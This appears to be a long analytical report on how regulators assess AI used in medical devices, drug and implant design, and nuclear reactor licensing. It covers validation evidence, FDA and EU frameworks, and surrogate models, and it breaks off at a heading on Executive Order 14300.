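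Software that only makes suggestions can still do harm. In 1998 the FDA approved the first program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists to check. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared 43 American screening centres and found that biopsies rose by about a fifth where radiologists used such software, with no clear increase in cancers found. The makers had shown that the software could find tumours, but not how radiologists would respond to false alarms. The need for a trial in real use should therefore depend on whether the software could change who gets treated. A petition discussed in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) instead asks the FDA to exempt radiology software that detects, diagnoses or prioritises disease from 510(k) review.

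The best-known case of an outside test contradicting a maker's figures involves a model that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, had reported that its model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it did so only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

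Epic's model had never gone through FDA review, although Abulibdeh and colleagues use this case as a warning about cleared devices. The case is better evidence of what can happen when a company doesn't have to show anyone its results before hospitals rely on its model. Epic has since revised the model.

Recalls offer some evidence about devices that the FDA did review. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Lee and colleagues, who found recalls for 6% of 950 AI devices, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. The early recalls suggest that more testing in real use would have caught some of the faults. But the 6% figure is hard to interpret, because some recalls only require a software update and many errors never lead to a recall, since a stroke that the software missed may look like one that the radiologist missed.

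### Examining software like a doctor

Most of these devices do one narrow job. A chatbot that answers patients' questions is much harder to test, because nobody can list everything a patient might say. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it should review such products. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, and the FDA left open whether the ideas in it would need new legislation.

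The paper places each function of a device on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relied on it. The least independent functions give information without recommending anything, such as a risk score for heart disease. Functions at the next level direct an action, such as telling someone to go to hospital. Above those are functions that act under a clinician's supervision, and then functions that act alone.

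Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on adjusting insulin is high-risk. When software acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. The risk may also be higher if the user is a patient, who is less able than a doctor to spot a mistake.

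The FDA suggests testing these devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. No exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners sample the doctor's knowledge and judgement, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. For a device, the exam would be a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests the maker can run thousands of times without involving patients. These would cover safety, clinical skill and whether the device still performs well when the people using it or the wording of their questions change. A device that carries out tasks in several steps would need further tests. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The tests apply to the finished device, so a high score for the underlying language model wouldn't be enough.

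### An insulin app on the FDA's grid

An insulin app built like UpDoc would have a language model that talks to the patient and a fixed algorithm that sets the dose. It would belong in the high-risk part of the grid because it directs an action and too much insulin can kill. The fixed algorithm reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the patient says "one fifteen" and the app records "one fifty", the algorithm will work correctly but calculate the dose from the wrong reading.

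The benchmarks could include thousands of simulated conversations. In some, the patient would feel shaky and sweaty, and the app would have to recognise low blood sugar and tell them to eat something sugary. In others, the patient would try to talk the app into exceeding the doctor's maximum dose. A patient with a European meter might report a reading of 5.5, which is about 99 in American units. The maker would repeat these conversations with different accents and wordings. The FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure, so an app that sent everyone to hospital wouldn't pass.

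If the app completed 3,000 independent conversations without a dangerous mistake, the zero-failure formula would support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations contain one. If 100,000 patients talked to it every day, there could still be up to 100 dangerous conversations a day. The claim would hold only if the simulated patients resembled the real ones.

The paper lists five ways to confirm benchmark results. For this app, they might work as follows:

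- **Retrospective evaluation:** the app processes recordings of past calls between patients and nurses.
- **Shadow deployment:** it listens to live calls and records what it would have said, but nobody acts on its answers.
- **Standardised patients:** actors play patients and talk to the app.
- **Clinician adjudication:** independent clinicians grade its answers in real cases.
- **Prospective study:** patients use the app while researchers track their health, possibly with a randomised comparison group.

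Recordings and shadow deployment should reveal how often the app mishears a number. They can't show whether patients follow its instructions correctly, because no patient receives them in these tests. Before approving such an app for wide use, a regulator should probably ask for a prospective study that compares blood sugar levels and dangerous lows with those under ordinary care. The FDA hasn't said what it would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid doesn't specify how much evidence each region needs, how it relates to the three existing device classes, or which software counts as a device.

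The result also depends on what the app is compared with. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA is considering comparing devices with a panel of qualified clinicians, typical clinicians in practice, or the care patients would get without the device. An app might do worse than a diabetes specialist but much better than a three-month wait for an appointment. Comparing it only with the specialist could keep a useful product from people who have no access to a specialist.

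The analogy with doctors has limits. An exam works for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about insulin can almost certainly tell 115 from 150. Language models have a less predictable mix of strengths and weaknesses, so a high score on hard questions is weaker evidence that they can answer easy ones. A bad doctor harms only their own patients, whereas every copy of a device may make the same mistake. Both differences are reasons to ask for more evidence about a device than about a newly qualified doctor.

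### How people responded to the FDA's paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked for refinements, and warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted developers held responsible for safety and performance. These groups argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, which is also a main reason for putting the burden of proof on developers.

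Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objected that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation. More importantly, Lenz noted that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should specify what a device with open-ended outputs is supposed to do, which determines what counts as passing. Adelard raised much the same problem about cameras that look for leaks. In the United States, the states license doctors, and some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

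The most contentious question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the focus on monitoring in an interview with MedTech Dive, but said vendors don't always keep their products working well.

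Monitoring is useful alongside testing, but it is a poor replacement for testing in high-risk devices because it finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. It also works only if someone checks how the device is performing. Epic's model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan results came out. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered to accept monitoring in place of some testing for other devices, but has been reluctant to follow through.

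### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act will treat an AI medical device as "high-risk" if it needs a notified body's certificate, as most diagnostic software does. Its maker will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use relevant and representative data, and keep technical records and automatic logs. It will also have to give users clear instructions, design the device so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The Act doesn't require trials of patient outcomes, so it wouldn't by itself close the gap that Abulibdeh and colleagues described.

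These duties were due to begin in August 2027, but amendments to the Act in July 2026 delayed them until 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Device law already requires risk management and technical documentation, so makers have complained about having to prove the same things twice. Under the amendments, the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already contains equivalent ones for AI. But its deadline for clarifying how this will work is also 2 August 2028, so companies might not learn which duties they can skip until the day those duties begin. The Commission must also ask for technical standards that satisfy both laws.

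The amendments went further for machinery, moving it to a part of the Act where far fewer obligations apply directly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed the same move for medical devices as part of a wider revision of EU device law. If the proposal is adopted, device makers would deal mainly with device law, and the Commission could add AI requirements to it later. Until then, makers have to prepare for the full list of obligations in 2028.

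## AI used to design medicines and medical devices

A molecule proposed by AI goes through the same trials as any other, so regulators have no reason to approve the model itself. They need evidence about the model only when its output replaces a test, because a mistake may then go unnoticed until volunteers take the drug in the first human trial.

Whether a company has to prove that a model is credible depends on how it uses the model. It has to do so if it submits a liver model's prediction instead of an animal study, but nobody outside the company needs to check the same model if it is used only to pick ten molecules out of ten thousand.

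### A drug that AI proposed

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills many patients within five years of diagnosis. The AI drug discovery company Insilico Medicine used one system to search biological data for a protein for a drug to act on. The search identified TNIK, which no approved drug for the disease targets. A second system generated molecules that might block TNIK. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies.

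The drug then went through the usual clinical trials. In June 2025, Xu and colleagues reported its phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine*, which was mainly designed to check safety. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. At least one adverse event occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on the placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on the placebo.

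That is encouraging but weak evidence. Given the published margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres, and the figure comes from the best of three dosing schedules. Only 54 people took the drug, so by the 3/p rule the trial could easily have missed a side effect that affects fewer than 1 in 18. Insilico has also been testing rentosertib in American patients, but approval would normally require far more people. The two trials behind nintedanib, an existing treatment, enrolled more than 1,000 patients for a year.

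None of this evidence depends on trusting Insilico's software. If the software chose the wrong protein, larger trials should show that the drug doesn't work.

### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces information to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI that saves a company work, for example by drafting an application, provided that this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

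This proviso is important because a drafting tool that drops a liver injury from a table of side effects has changed the evidence. According to RAPS's *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI*, the drug lobby group PhRMA asked the FDA to state that AI with no effect on safety, quality or reliability is outside its authority. However, the FDA often can't know whether a tool had such an effect without checking.

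The guidance is still a draft. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists what the agency issued for drugs between January and 20 October 2026. Companies are already using AI without one. The FDA's drug centre had received over 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, most of them for cancer drugs, according to RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*.

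On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* explains that the principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence, from nonclinical studies to manufacturing. They are not formal guidance, and Jones Day's *EMA and FDA Align on Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) describes them as high-level. Their main value is probably that companies can now expect similar questions from both agencies.

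### The seven steps

The draft guidance sets out seven steps for a company that wants to use a model's output as evidence:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope in answering that question, including what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that level of risk.
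5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk depends on how much the answer relies on the model (its influence) and how bad it would be to get the answer wrong (the consequence). The risk is roughly influence times consequence, though the FDA rates both by judgement and doesn't calculate a product. An inaccurate model can still be low-risk if people rely on it very little.

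The FDA gives the example of a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory results and characteristics such as age, and let those at low risk go home. This decision will depend on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from help, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

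The FDA's example stops at this third step, but invented numbers can show what would come next. Suppose the company tests the model on records of 600 participants from a trial it wasn't trained on. Twelve of them, or 1 in 50, had the reaction. The model rates 300 of the 600 as low-risk, and none of those 300 had it. The model has clearly learned something, but by the 3/p rule, 300 cases without a reaction support only the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 low-risk participants will have one. If the company sends 500 low-risk participants home, as many as five could have the reaction there.

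If that isn't good enough, the FDA suggests several options. The company could add other evidence so that the model no longer decides alone, test the model more rigorously, or train it on more data. It could add safeguards, such as a wearable monitor and a room near the hospital. It could also try another kind of model or drop the idea. The safest option may be to have the model make predictions during the next trial while all participants still stay overnight, which would produce more test cases without endangering anyone.

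If a doctor makes the final decision, the FDA wants the company to test the doctor and the model together. A doctor who accepts every recommendation does not correct any of the model's errors.

The FDA's other example is less convincing. A factory uses AI to check from images whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence of an error is high. But staff also measure a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. Suppose 1 vial in 1,000 is underfilled and staff measure 20 vials per batch. The sample has only about a 2% chance of including an underfilled vial. Sampling would reveal a machine that underfills every vial, but the factory relies almost entirely on the AI to detect occasional bad ones.

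Because neither example goes beyond step three, companies can't tell how much evidence the FDA would want for a high-risk model. Tala Fakhouri, who helped to write the guidance and now advises drug companies, says the FDA left it flexible on purpose. But she told Trang (2026), in *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong*, that companies were responding by reading it as conservatively as possible, and she urged the FDA to publish worked cases.

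One large drug company wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate its code into another programming language. FDA rules last updated in 2002 require companies to validate that such software works in a repeatable way, and companies used to prove this with screenshots of every click. Fakhouri called it "insane" to treat a language model like this, since it may give a different answer each time. Claude only proposes a translation and doesn't have to prove it correct, so a better approach may be for the company to run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the results. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to publish guidance on assuring AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical studies.

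### The same method for simulated devices

The FDA based the first three steps on V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for computer simulations of medical devices. Users of V&V 40 also define a question and a context of use, assess the model risk, and then decide how good each part of the evidence has to be.

A hip implant might come in twelve sizes. Testing all of them in a machine that flexes them millions of times would be slow and expensive, so the maker simulates all twelve and tests only the one under the most stress. Under V&V 40, the maker would first verify the simulation, partly by dividing the virtual implant into smaller and smaller pieces until the calculated stress stops changing. Then it would validate the simulation by attaching strain gauges to a real implant and comparing the readings with the predictions. Finally, it would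 assess whether that comparison applies to the question the simulation is meant to answer. Good agreement on a medium-sized implant under a steady load is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for the smallest one when the patient stumbles.

When a simulation picks which implant size to test, it has a high influence on that choice, even though it has no influence on whether the implant passes the physical test. If it picks the wrong size, the maker will test a strong implant and sell a weak one. Because the model's influence depends on the question being asked, the standard makes users write down the exact question before they rate the risk.

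The same model can also get a different rating when its context changes. In 2019, Tina Morrison and colleagues applied V&V 40 to a simulation of how much a pump damages blood cells. They considered two uses for the pump, in a heart-lung machine during surgery and as support for a failing heart. Supporting a failing heart is riskier for the patient, so the simulation needs stronger evidence for that use.

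V&V 40 was written for physics-based models. Their basis in physics gives engineers some reason to trust them slightly outside the conditions they have tested. Engineers have no such reason to trust a model that has only learned patterns from data, so the FDA's guidance adds many questions about data, such as where the training data came from, whether they represent the right patients, and how the company kept the test data separate.

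### A model that reads liver biopsies

American and European regulators have accepted one AI tool as a source of trial evidence. AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, reads liver biopsies from patients with MASH (formerly called NASH), a severe form of fatty liver disease. To find out whether a drug works, pathologists score fat, inflammation, damaged cells and scarring in liver samples taken before and after treatment. They often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier scores.

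Such disagreement can hide a drug's effect. Suppose that 30% of patients on a drug really improve, compared with 10% on a placebo. A trial with perfect readings would need about 60 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If pathologists misjudge one patient in five, they will record improvement in 38% of patients on the drug and 26% on the placebo, and the trial will need about 230 patients per group for the same chance.

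PathAI trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists. Pulaski and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) compared expert pathologists working with and without the tool. The pathologists judged inflammation and damaged cells more accurately with it, and were no worse at judging fat and scarring. The EMA's medicines committee accepted AIM-NASH in March 2025 for use in trials, with a pathologist checking its readings. The FDA did the same in December through its programme for qualifying drug development tools. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) lists the agency's first AI-based drug development tool among the year's achievements.

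Qualification means that any drug company can use the tool for the stated purpose without justifying it from scratch. It doesn't cover other purposes, such as diagnosing patients. This limit is sensible because the tool's errors have different effects in different settings. In a randomised trial, random errors affect both groups and mostly make a good drug look less effective. Errors that affect only one group are more dangerous because they could make a useless drug look effective. This could happen if a drug cleared fat from the liver and the model mistook the changed tissue for reduced inflammation. The pathologist's check offers some protection against this, as long as it is done carefully.

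### Replacing animal tests with predictions

In 2022 Congress clarified that companies can use results from human cells grown in the laboratory and from computer models to support an application to begin human trials. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, partly by accepting such results. A year later the FDA reported that it had eliminated unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies, a common type of biological drug, and had expanded approaches that can replace cancer studies needing more than 1,000 animals per product.

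The law firm Spencer Fane gives the usual argument for the change, which is that more than 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those drugs fail when they don't work in people or the company runs out of money, and the figure leaves out the toxic drugs that animal tests kept from reaching people.

TGN1412, the antibody that monkeys tolerated but human volunteers did not, is a better argument for using models of human biology. Later calculations suggested that the volunteers' dose, though small, could occupy about 90% of the target receptors in a human body. A model could have revealed the danger that the monkey tests missed. In June 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using such models, instead of animal toxicology, to choose the first human dose for some drugs with complex mechanisms. Companies asked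 for more clarity and more freedom to change the dose in early trials, according to RAPS's *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach*.

The FDA's broader draft, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (March 2026), also leaves out drug discovery and requires a context of use. Developers should also show that a method is relevant to human biology, works reliably, and suits its purpose. The FDA will consider even unvalidated methods, because reviewers weigh the results together with everything else they know about the drug. This is reasonable when a prediction adds to other evidence, but much less so when it replaces that evidence.

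Skin allergy testing shows what it takes to replace an animal test successfully. Biologists know the main steps by which a chemical causes an allergy, starting when it binds to proteins in the skin. Laboratory tests can check these steps separately, and one accepted method combines two such tests with a computer prediction based on the chemical's structure. The FDA has accepted methods of this type in place of tests on mice.

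The liver is harder because drugs can damage it in many ways, some of which nobody understands. To show with 95% confidence that its model misses fewer than 1 in 20 harmful drugs, a company would have to test the model on 59 harmful drugs it had not seen in training, and the model would have to flag all of them. An FDA reference list contains about 190 drugs of the greatest concern for liver injury, which is enough for such a test, but the list is public and developers have probably trained on much of it. A new molecule may also be unlike anything on the list, especially if another model designed it.

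Progress will therefore probably come one organ and one type of drug at a time. Experts interviewed for Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* said drug development is still a long way from meaningfully removing animals. The rules also overlap, since a liver model that uses machine learning falls under both the March draft and the AI guidance. AACR (2026), an association of cancer researchers, has asked the FDA to consider limiting the newer draft mainly to laboratory methods.

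### Could trials miss the hazards of AI-made drugs?

There are three reasons to doubt that ordinary tests work as well on AI-designed products as on others. If they don't, the case for leaving the design tools unregulated is weaker.

AI-designed drugs may work through unfamiliar mechanisms, as rentosertib does. Toxicologists decide which organs to monitor partly from experience with similar drugs, so a drug that works in a new way may harm organs they aren't monitoring. But this is true of every first drug of its kind, including TGN1412, which human scientists designed. A new mechanism should therefore prompt closer monitoring whether AI or a person proposed it. AI might still raise the overall risk if it makes such drugs much more common.

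A subtler problem is that a model can learn to design molecules that pass safety tests without being safe. Suppose it proposes millions of molecules and keeps those that score best on a standard test for liver damage. Some will be harmless, but others will damage the liver in ways the test can't detect. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for these molecules than for one a chemist designed without the test in mind. Human trials mostly avoid this problem because their results don't exist yet when the model selects molecules. Companies could reduce it at earlier stages by keeping at least one good test out of the design process, just as they keep test data out of a model's training.

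AI could also produce more drug candidates than trials can test. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, so if 1,000 useless drugs enter final trials instead of 100, about 25 will pass instead of two or three. The cost of trials limits this, since a company with 1,000 candidates still has to choose a few. For some diseases, patients are scarcer than money, but several drugs can be tested against one placebo group. Ten separate trials with 100 patients on each drug and 100 on each placebo need 2,000 people, while ten drugs that share a placebo group of 100 need 1,100. In June 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on master protocols, which allow shared placebo groups.

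There is little sign so far that AI is bringing many bad drugs into trials. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 molecules discovered with AI had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI has become good at designing molecules people can tolerate and isn't yet much better than people at predicting which ones will work.

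### An implant that never has a trial

The principle is weakest for devices, because many reach patients without a clinical trial. Suppose a company asks an AI to design a lighter hip implant, and the AI replaces the solid metal stem with a lattice that no engineer would have drawn. The company applies for 510(k) clearance by comparing the implant with an older, solid one that has the same intended use. If the new implant passes the standard strength tests, the FDA may accept that the lattice raises no new kinds of safety questions.

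A test might require six implants to each survive five million loads, equivalent to a few years of walking. If all six pass, the result supports only the claim that fewer than about 40% of such implants would break under those conditions. Engineers accept such a small sample because they test at demanding loads and know how solid metal stems behave. Human designers also tend to leave more metal than the test requires. An AI told to remove weight until the implant only just passes will remove that extra metal. The new implant could then have the same test results as the old one but be much more likely to break when a patient falls.

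The FDA could deal with this without approving the AI itself. It could ask whether the company used the standard test as a design target and, if so, require other tests, such as loading the implant sideways or until it breaks. It should also ask whether the company used the same simulation to shape the lattice and to choose which size to test, since one error could then affect both. The DePuy hip that failed after 510(k) clearance had no AI in its design, so the underlying weakness is in the 510(k) route, though AI design makes it easier to exploit, even by accident.

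Some companies go further and design a new implant for each patient. Carlsmed sells spinal implants that it shapes from a patient's scans using AI, and the FDA cleared them through 510(k). The maker can't use an implant after testing it to destruction, so it has to show that every shape within set limits is safe. If software chooses the shape, the maker also has to show that the chosen shape stays within those limits and suits the patient's spine. The software is then making a decision about each patient, so the regulator has the same reasons to examine it as any other medical software.

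## AI used to design and license reactors

Regulators can mostly ignore the software that proposed a drug, because trials later test the drug itself on patients. They can't ignore AI as easily with a reactor, because developers have to calculate how the plant would behave in an accident. If AI introduces a mistake into that calculation, there may be no later test to catch it. How closely a regulator needs to examine the AI depends on whether it proposed the design, replaced the physics code or wrote the application.

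### Searching for a better core

A boiling water reactor holds several hundred bundles of fuel rods, and engineers decide where each one goes whenever they refuel. There are about 10⁸² ways to arrange just 60 different bundles, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Search software can help, and NRC staff have been developing a tool called BALTO to look for core designs that meet safety and efficiency goals. AI can also help produce experimental evidence. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) applies a neural network to the design of criticality experiments, in which physicists measure small assemblies of nuclear material to check their codes and data.

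How the AI found a design matters much less if engineers then run that design through a validated code. But a search can favor layouts whose temperatures the code underestimates. Suppose the code's error in predicting peak fuel temperature varies randomly between layouts, with a standard deviation of 10°C, and an AI compares 10,000 layouts that all have the same true peak temperature. It will pick the one with the lowest predicted temperature, which will on average be about 39°C hotter than predicted. A margin of 20°C would cover the error for about 98% of layouts, but almost never for the one the AI picks.

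Real layouts differ in quality and similar layouts share errors, so the effect would usually be smaller. Engineers can also guard against it by keeping a second code out of the search and using it only to check the winning layout, much as a drug company can keep one good toxicity test out of the design process. Start-up measurements would catch some remaining errors, but only those that show up in normal operation.

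### A neural network in place of a physics code

A physics code can take hours to simulate one accident. A neural network trained on the code's results, called a surrogate, can approximate the simulation in a fraction of a second. According to *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026), engineers have accepted a modest loss of accuracy for this speed, but the full codes "remain indispensable for licensing studies".

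A company that wanted to use a surrogate in its safety analysis would first have to state the conditions under which the surrogate is valid. Listing the range of each input in the training data isn't enough, because the training runs may include few of the possible combinations of inputs. If there are 20 inputs and each is either high or low, there are about a million combinations, and 10,000 training runs can cover at most 1% of them. The surrogate may still do well on the rest, because temperatures usually change smoothly as the inputs change, but the company would have to test this.

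Engineers also have to subtract the surrogate's error from the safety margin. For example, the temperature limit for the fuel's cladding is 1,204°C, and a surrogate might predict that 97.5% of outcomes fall below 1,060°C. The surrogate is fast enough to run a million times, so engineers know its 1,060°C figure almost exactly. If they then run the physics code on 119 new random cases and find that the surrogate never underestimates the temperature by more than 45°C, the same reasoning that led to 59 runs lets them be 95% confident that the underestimate is no larger than 45°C in at least 97.5% of cases.

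At most 2.5% of outcomes break the first figure and at most 2.5% break the second. At least 95% therefore stay below

1,060 + 45 = 1,105°C

and the plant meets the limit with 99°C to spare. But the engineers could have answered the question with 59 runs of the physics code and no surrogate at all. Better statistical methods might need fewer than 119 test runs, but a surrogate is mainly worth the trouble when engineers can reuse it, for example on thousands of accident sequences or fuel arrangements. The test cases then have to cover every context of use, to borrow the FDA's term.

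A surrogate can fail badly outside its training data without any warning. For example, the zirconium in fuel cladding reacts faster with steam as it gets hotter, but a network trained only on runs in which the cladding stayed below 900°C has very few examples of this. It might predict a gentle rise where the real temperature would run away, which is what the limit is meant to prevent. A simple program can check whether each input is within the training range and send doubtful cases back to the physics code, though unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to detect.

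Even a perfect surrogate copies the errors of the code it learned from, so comparing it with that code alone would not reveal them. In *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT to plan a surrogate for a reactor physics code. Its plan sensibly included validation against established experiments, such as the LOFT tests in Idaho.

### Which American rules apply

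The NRC has no rules written specifically for surrogates. A review for the agency found possible gaps concerning AI in 71 of its regulatory guides and sorted them into eight categories, including "special computations". Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, nevertheless thought the existing regulations were flexible enough for many uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). A working group then considered nine options, ranked writing new rules among the least attractive, and preferred guidance fitted to each use, as Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. Dennis also acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

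Until that guidance exists, a surrogate has to satisfy the general rules on testing and quality. The testing rule, section 50.43(e), applies to new types of reactor. An applicant that doesn't test a prototype must have enough data on the safety features to assess its analytical tools over a sufficient range of conditions, including accidents. A surrogate can't supply those data because it was trained on the output of one of the tools being assessed. Part 53 has a similar requirement.

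In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that keeps this requirement but adds another way to meet it. The Department of Energy and the Department of War (formerly Defense) can authorise demonstration reactors, and an applicant for a commercial licence can now cite such an authorisation as evidence that the design works. The applicant must explain how the earlier approval satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in design, site or hazards.

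The main quality rule, Appendix B to Part 50, requires companies to check their designs, for example by a different calculation or a test. The checker can be a colleague of the original designer but not the designer. The rule was written with people in mind. Two engineers who rely on the same surrogate model would satisfy its wording but could both miss the same error.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a streamlined alternative to Appendix B. It would match quality requirements to the importance of the equipment and remove the agency's oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). This could matter for AI because many power companies would presumably buy a surrogate from a supplier. The same package would relax prior review of changes to analysis methods, which might include replacing a physics code with a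 neural network. Comments closed on 31 August, and in early December the package still appeared to be only a proposal, so Appendix B and the existing limits on changing methods continue to apply.

### A licence application written in a day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. The tool, Gordian, was made by the start-up Everstar and ran on Microsoft's cloud. It converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the form the NRC expects.

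Gordian looks up passages in source documents and has a language model write text that cites them, so the model is less likely to make things up. Experts had written instructions for each step, including which rules applied to each section and how the tool should check its own work. The one-day figure doesn't seem to include this preparation or the time an expert later spent reviewing the result.

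The reviewer checked the document's accuracy, completeness, consistency and grammar. The department said the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth", but according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the reviewer more modestly called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft.

The document covered only chapter 5 of an application, and it was incomplete because the preliminary analysis was. A department spokesperson described Gordian's ability to point out missing and inconsistent information as a strength. That seems fair, since flagging a gap is much safer than filling it with plausible text.

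Gordian also had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's fuel normally runs at up to 1,200°C and must never exceed 1,600°C. If a draft gives 1,200°C as the safety limit, the plant may have to shut down unnecessarily. If it gives 1,600°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the plant with no safety margin. Both numbers would appear in the source documents and be cited correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the citations would miss the mistake.

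The NRC didn't review the document from the demonstration as part of a real application, so nobody knows whether the agency would have had more questions about it than about one written by people. The department didn't report how many errors the expert found or how long it took to fix them. The tool worked from public documents, whereas a real application contains confidential designs and would need a secure system. The department plans to add a second AI tool to review the drafts and a scoring system to rate Gordian's performance. It also wants to try the method on safety analyses it has already approved.

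### Where licensing time goes

After an application is drafted and submitted, the NRC questions the applicant about it. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) presented an analysis by Argonne National Laboratory of more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors. The analysis found that 95% of the exchanges involved no issue that blocked progress. Dave proposed that AI agents for the NRC and the applicant settle these exchanges, and estimated that licensing would then take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with about seven years and $500 million for NuScale, a small reactor.

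I doubt that AI agents could save this much. NuScale spent much of its money on the engineering work behind the application, and the analysis counts exchanges rather than the time they took. If 950 routine questions took a week each and 50 serious ones took 40 weeks each, the routine ones would account for less than a third of the total time. Dave's own conclusions give smaller savings of 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour. It is also easier to call an exchange routine once the question has been answered. A question about a pump's test records may look clerical, but the answer could show that the engineers tested the wrong pump.

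The finding is still useful. If the company already has the information needed to answer most questions, a tool that finds it in an hour could save weeks without changing anyone's judgement about safety.

### The deadlines in Executive Order 14300

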